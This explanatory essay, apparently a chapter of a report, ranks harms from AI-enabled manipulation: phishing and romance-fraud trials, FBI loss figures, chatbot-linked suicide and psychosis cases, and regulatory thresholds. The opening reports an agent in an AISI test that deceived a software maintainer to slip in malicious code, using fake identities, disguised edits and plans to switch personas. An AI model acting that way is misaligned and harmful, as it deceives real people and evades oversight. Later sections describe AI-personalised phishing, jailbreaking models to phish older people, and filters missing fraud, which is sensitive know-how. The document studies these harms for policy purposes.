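In July 2026, an AI agent tried to manipulate someone who had not signed up for any experiment. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had given AI models internet access while testing whether they could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anyone can propose a change to such a project, but a maintainer, who looks after the code, has to approve it.

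The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to approve it.

Nobody had told the agent to deceive people, but AISI had switched off some of the model's usual safeguards, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It is still unclear how far the agent treated the maintainer as a real person rather than part of a fictional test.

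## Which techniques do the most harm?

Fraud causes the largest measured losses, although AI's share of them is unknown. According to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), people reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, including $893 million in complaints that mentioned AI. Chatbots may also have contributed to suicides and psychotic episodes, which are worse than most financial losses, but the evidence doesn't show how often. Supplying plenty of facts, the technique that changes the most minds in experiments, seems to play little part in the fraud or the psychological harm.

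### What a comparison needs

How much harm a technique does depends on five things:

- the number of people it reaches
- the share of them who engage with it
- the chance that it succeeds with someone who engages
- the loss when it succeeds
- the share of that loss that nobody can undo

Multiplying the five factors gives a rough estimate of total harm. Persuasion experiments mostly measure the third, so the most effective technique can easily be one of the less harmful ones.

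A phishing email tries to trick people into clicking a link or handing over a password, and spear phishing tailors the email to the recipient. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested both on about 7,700 people at a university. Of those who received an email personalised by AI, 10.0% clicked, compared with 24.2% for emails personalised by a human.

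The human's emails were 2.4 times as effective, but the AI's cost only about $0.03 each. If a human writer costs $15 an hour and needs ten minutes per email, each email costs $2.50. With $1,000, a criminal could then send 400 human-written emails and get about 97 clicks, or 33,000 AI-written ones and get about 3,300. If every click led to the same loss, the AI emails would do over 30 times as much harm.

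Losses vary just as widely. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security company Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up only 0.1% of phishing emails but is involved in 66% of data breaches.

### AI-written phishing

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) ran a smaller trial for *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, emailing 101 people who had signed up for a study. The table shows the share who clicked in each trial.

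| Type of email | 101 recruits | About 7,700 people at a university |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | n/a |
| Personalised by a human | 54% | 24.2% |

Personalisation clearly worked in both trials. At the university, generic emails did equally badly whether a human or an AI wrote them, so the personal details probably mattered more than the quality of the writing. Personal data added very little in political conversations, but a phishing email has only one chance to persuade. Personalising an email doesn't take much information, though, as people with a low to medium amount of public information about them clicked most often.

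The trials disagree about whether AI matches a human. The smaller one had about 25 people per group, so the true gap between AI and human could be more than 25 percentage points either way. The university researchers used only free models on their own computers and did not try to optimise the emails, so a determined criminal would probably do better than 10%. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), a preprint, had already reported the smaller trial's click rates, so that trial is older than its publication date suggests.

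Neither trial measured losses. Someone who clicks may still close the page before typing in a password, and a bank may stop a payment.

*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025) reports another test, in which AI-written emails compromised 12 of 108 older people (11%). That is close to the 10% in the university test, but the two designs differ too much to show whether age makes people more vulnerable.

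People have trouble recognising these emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants with moderate knowledge of phishing rated AI-written examples as realistic and not very suspicious. Emails that seemed more personalised tended to arouse less suspicion (a correlation of −0.49 across 35 emails).

Software may do better. Heiding and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet classify 381 emails, and it got 97.25% of them right without flagging any legitimate ones. However, a test of this size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 1%, which would be a nuisance for a company that receives thousands of emails a day. Criminals can also change their emails once they know what a filter catches.

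### Romance fraud

Some fraudsters spend weeks building an affectionate relationship with someone by text message before steering them towards a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI could build that kind of trust. For a week, 22 people exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, one human and one AI. The participants believed both were human.

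On the last day, each partner asked participants to install a harmless app. The researchers report that 46% installed it when the AI asked and 18% when the human asked, or about ten people compared with four. Participants also trusted the AI more and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages, and one described it as "almost addictive".

The human partners were a weak comparison. They worked at a university and had six hours of training, whereas real fraudsters have months of practice. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, and some people may have preferred the productivity tool. Installing a free app is much easier than sending someone your savings, so the 46% can't be used as the success rate of a real fraud.

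Some participants briefly doubted that their AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much. Three widely used safety filters did worse, detecting 0.0% of the romance-fraud conversations. These filters screen for content like threats or hate speech, which a message asking how someone's day went doesn't contain. To detect this kind of fraud, a filter would have to analyze the whole relationship or detect when the conversation turns to money.

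Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 insiders from fraud compounds in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficked and forced to work there. All 34 of those interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate and polish messages and draft replies. Nobody described a fraud that AI ran from start to finish. Insiders explained that forced labour still cost less than commercial AI, and that senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim pays.

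That could change as AI gets cheaper. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on finding victims and winning their trust, and the trial suggests AI can handle these stages. Automating more of this work might reduce the number of forced workers but increase the number of victims.

### What the official figures show

The FBI began recording whether complaints mention AI in 2025, so its data can't show a trend yet. The table shows how much of the reported losses came from complaints that mention AI.

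| Type of crime | All reported losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Fraudulent business emails | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and similar fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |

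These shares are probably too low, because victims can report AI only if they noticed it. The FBI concludes that many don't realise how much AI may be involved. If every insider who was asked used ChatGPT daily, AI was presumably used in far more than 2% of romance fraud. However, some complaints may mention AI for another reason, such as a fake investment in an "AI trading" product.

Even a perfect count of frauds that involved AI wouldn't show how much AI added to the losses. A fraudster who uses ChatGPT to correct his grammar might have taken the same money without it. Average losses don't show this either. In investment fraud, complaints that mentioned AI had a higher average loss than complaints overall, about $145,000 compared with $118,500. In romance fraud they had a lower one, about $30,000 compared with about $40,000.

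Other agencies offer less detail about AI:

- The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC (2026), counted about $16 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, but its announcement doesn't separate out AI. Its figures overlap with those of other agencies, so they can't be added to the FBI's. An FTC official told The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones.
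- Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) describes fraud as the fastest-growing area of organised crime. According to its chapters on AI and fraud, criminals use AI to impersonate bank staff, write scripts for call centres and screen victims by voice before a human takes over. The chapters put no figure on the resulting losses.
- INTERPOL (2026) claims that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable, but its announcement doesn't explain how it arrived at that number. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable. Neither figure measures what victims lose.

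In the FTC's data, some of the costliest impersonation frauds start with a fake security alert, often in a bank's name, that persuades people to move their money to "protect" it. Fear and false urgency added little when a chatbot promoted an invented fund in the experiments, but they seem to work well on people who believe they are about to lose their savings.

Victims sometimes get their money back. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million. That was 58% of the money at stake in the 3,900 cases it took up, but only about 3% of all reported losses, and freezing money doesn't guarantee its return.

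Many victims don't try to recover their money because they don't know they have lost it. Of the 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% were unaware of the fraud. The FBI referred 38 of the 3,780, or 1%, to specialists for suicide intervention, so counting only money would understate the harm.

### Suicide, psychosis and dependence

The evidence on severe psychological harm from chatbots comes from developers, clinicians and court cases. Each can establish something different.

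In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.15% was roughly 1.2 million people and 0.07% was roughly 560,000.

These figures show that many people in crisis talk to a chatbot, but not that the chatbot harmed them. Among any 800 million people, some would be suicidal whatever software they used. The estimates are also OpenAI's own, and the company cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure. Nobody has measured how many people ChatGPT pushed towards suicide or how many it talked out of it. If it pushed one in 10,000 of the 1.2 million towards suicide, that would be 120 people, but it might also have talked as many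 out of it.

In 2025, psychiatrists in San Francisco reported that a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. The chatbot told her she wasn't crazy. But she had slept very little and was taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis. The case shows that a chatbot can reinforce a delusion, but not whether the chatbot caused her illness or how common such cases are.

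Court cases can reveal private conversations, but they don't always end in a finding. Megan Garcia sued the companion app Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and doesn't decide whether they are. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

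The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT repeatedly urged him to seek help. ChatGPT could have done all of these things over the same long series of conversations. It is much harder to show what would have happened without the chatbot than to establish from transcripts what it wrote.

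None of these cases requires a hidden objective. A chatbot that agrees with a user about everything may reinforce a delusion even if nobody intended to manipulate the user. Whether these cases count as manipulation is therefore debatable, but they matter when ranking techniques by outcome.

### Comparing the four

The table applies the five factors to fraud, hidden product promotion, political persuasion and emotional dependence. The figures come from different countries and experiments, so multiplying them down a column would not give a meaningful total.

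| Factor | Fraud | Hidden promotion | Political persuasion | Emotional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | Not measured; 22,364 complaints mentioned AI in 2025 | Not measured | Over 3 million texts from one American firm | Not measured |
| Share who engage | Not measured; 10% clicked on AI-personalised emails in one trial | Not measured | About one conversation per 86 texts | Not measured |
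| Chance of success | Not measured for money | 61% chose a sponsored book, against 22% on a search page | About one American voter in 25 changed their voting intention | One extra person in 23 showed a warning sign after a month |
| Loss per success | About $40,000 per complaint mentioning AI | Not measured | No agreed measure | None detected in emotional health after a month; longer-term loss not measured |
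| Can it be undone? | 58% of the money frozen in selected cases; otherwise not measured | Not measured | A third to a half of the effect remained after a month, but a vote is final | Not measured |

Fraud ranks first on the available evidence because it is the only one of the four with large, documented losses. Its lead partly reflects better record-keeping, since fraud victims can tell the police how much they lost, while someone whose chatbot recommended a mediocre fund has no reason to report anything.

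Hidden promotion could therefore cost people more in total than the records show. If a chatbot steered a million customers into funds that each cost them an extra $50 a year, they would lose $50 million a year. It would take about 345 investment frauds to cause the same loss, at the average of $145,000 in complaints that mention AI. But most people could absorb a loss of $50, while someone who lost $145,000 might also lose their home. A fair comparison has to give more weight to losses that ruin people, which is a reason to rank fraud higher.

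Political persuasion is the hardest to rank by harm. Someone who changes their vote after hearing accurate arguments arguably hasn't been harmed, and if false claims changed it, much of the harm falls on other people. Eight weeks of quiet argument had only a small effect, which suggests that the total harm has been modest so far, but even a small effect could do great harm in a close election.

Emotional dependence has the widest range of possible outcomes. The average user in a month-long trial was no worse off, but a few users could be severely harmed without changing the average much. If chatbots cause even a small share of the deaths that families blame on them, many people would reasonably rank this harm above fraud.

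### If bypassing someone's judgement is itself the harm

This ranking counts only outcome harm, but Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation always does process harm as well, even when it fails.

Counting process harm makes techniques that reach many people look worse, even if they rarely succeed. The chatbot that argued quietly for eight weeks barely changed anyone's opinion, so it did almost no outcome harm. But it tried to influence people without their knowledge, and arguably wronged everyone it raised the policy with. Hidden promotion also moves up the ranking, because a chatbot that secretly favours a sponsor misleads customers whether or not they buy anything. Companion apps that make people feel guilty for leaving move up too.

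Emotional dependence may rank lower if nobody intended to cause it. A friendly chatbot that takes up too much of someone's evening could harm them without bypassing their judgement. Open persuasion with accurate facts would also rank low, even when the advice turns out badly.

Romance fraud stays near the top either way. The fraudster lies for weeks about who they are, what they feel and what they want, and then takes the victim's money. Most people would consider the lying alone worse than a chatbot pressing a user to stay when they say goodbye.

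However, process harm has no unit of measurement, so nobody can say how many guilt trips are as bad as one fraud. Anyone who accepts Shlomo Cohen's view that manipulation is often harmless will give small cases like guilt trips very little weight.

### Where institutions draw the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system meets all of these conditions:

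- It has the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Regulators don't have to prove that a company meant to manipulate anyone, because an effect is enough. But they do have to show more than process harm. The Act's preamble describes significant harm in terms of physical health, psychological health and financial interests, and includes harm that builds up over time. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Loneliness isn't on that list, although a lonely person may qualify for another reason.

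*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's exploratory "critical capability level" for models that someone could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. The level depends on what a model is capable of, so a model could reach it before anyone had used it to cause harm.

DeepMind's experiments measure only minor effects because causing severe harm in a test would be unethical. King warns that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in real life. Akbulut and colleagues defend measuring small harms partly because they could add up to a large harm across society.

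OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The framework sets out how OpenAI handles the most dangerous capabilities, and its first version, in December 2023, listed persuasion as one of four risks to track. OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

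The revised framework concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Losses from all the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025, whether or not AI was involved, would fall well short of that financial threshold. The definition may suit biological weapons, but it leaves out most of the harm manipulation is likely to do.

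The International AI Safety Report 2026, which independent experts wrote to inform governments, sets no threshold. It concluded in February 2026 that people were using AI for manipulation in the real world, but not yet widely.

A chatbot that steered customers like Nadia into a fund that charged them an extra $50 a year in fees would probably fall below both companies' thresholds. Article 5 might cover it if regulators added up all its customers' losses over many years, but that is untested. Ordinary consumer law, which already restricts misleading sales practices, may be more useful to her, but only if someone finds out what the chatbot was told to do.
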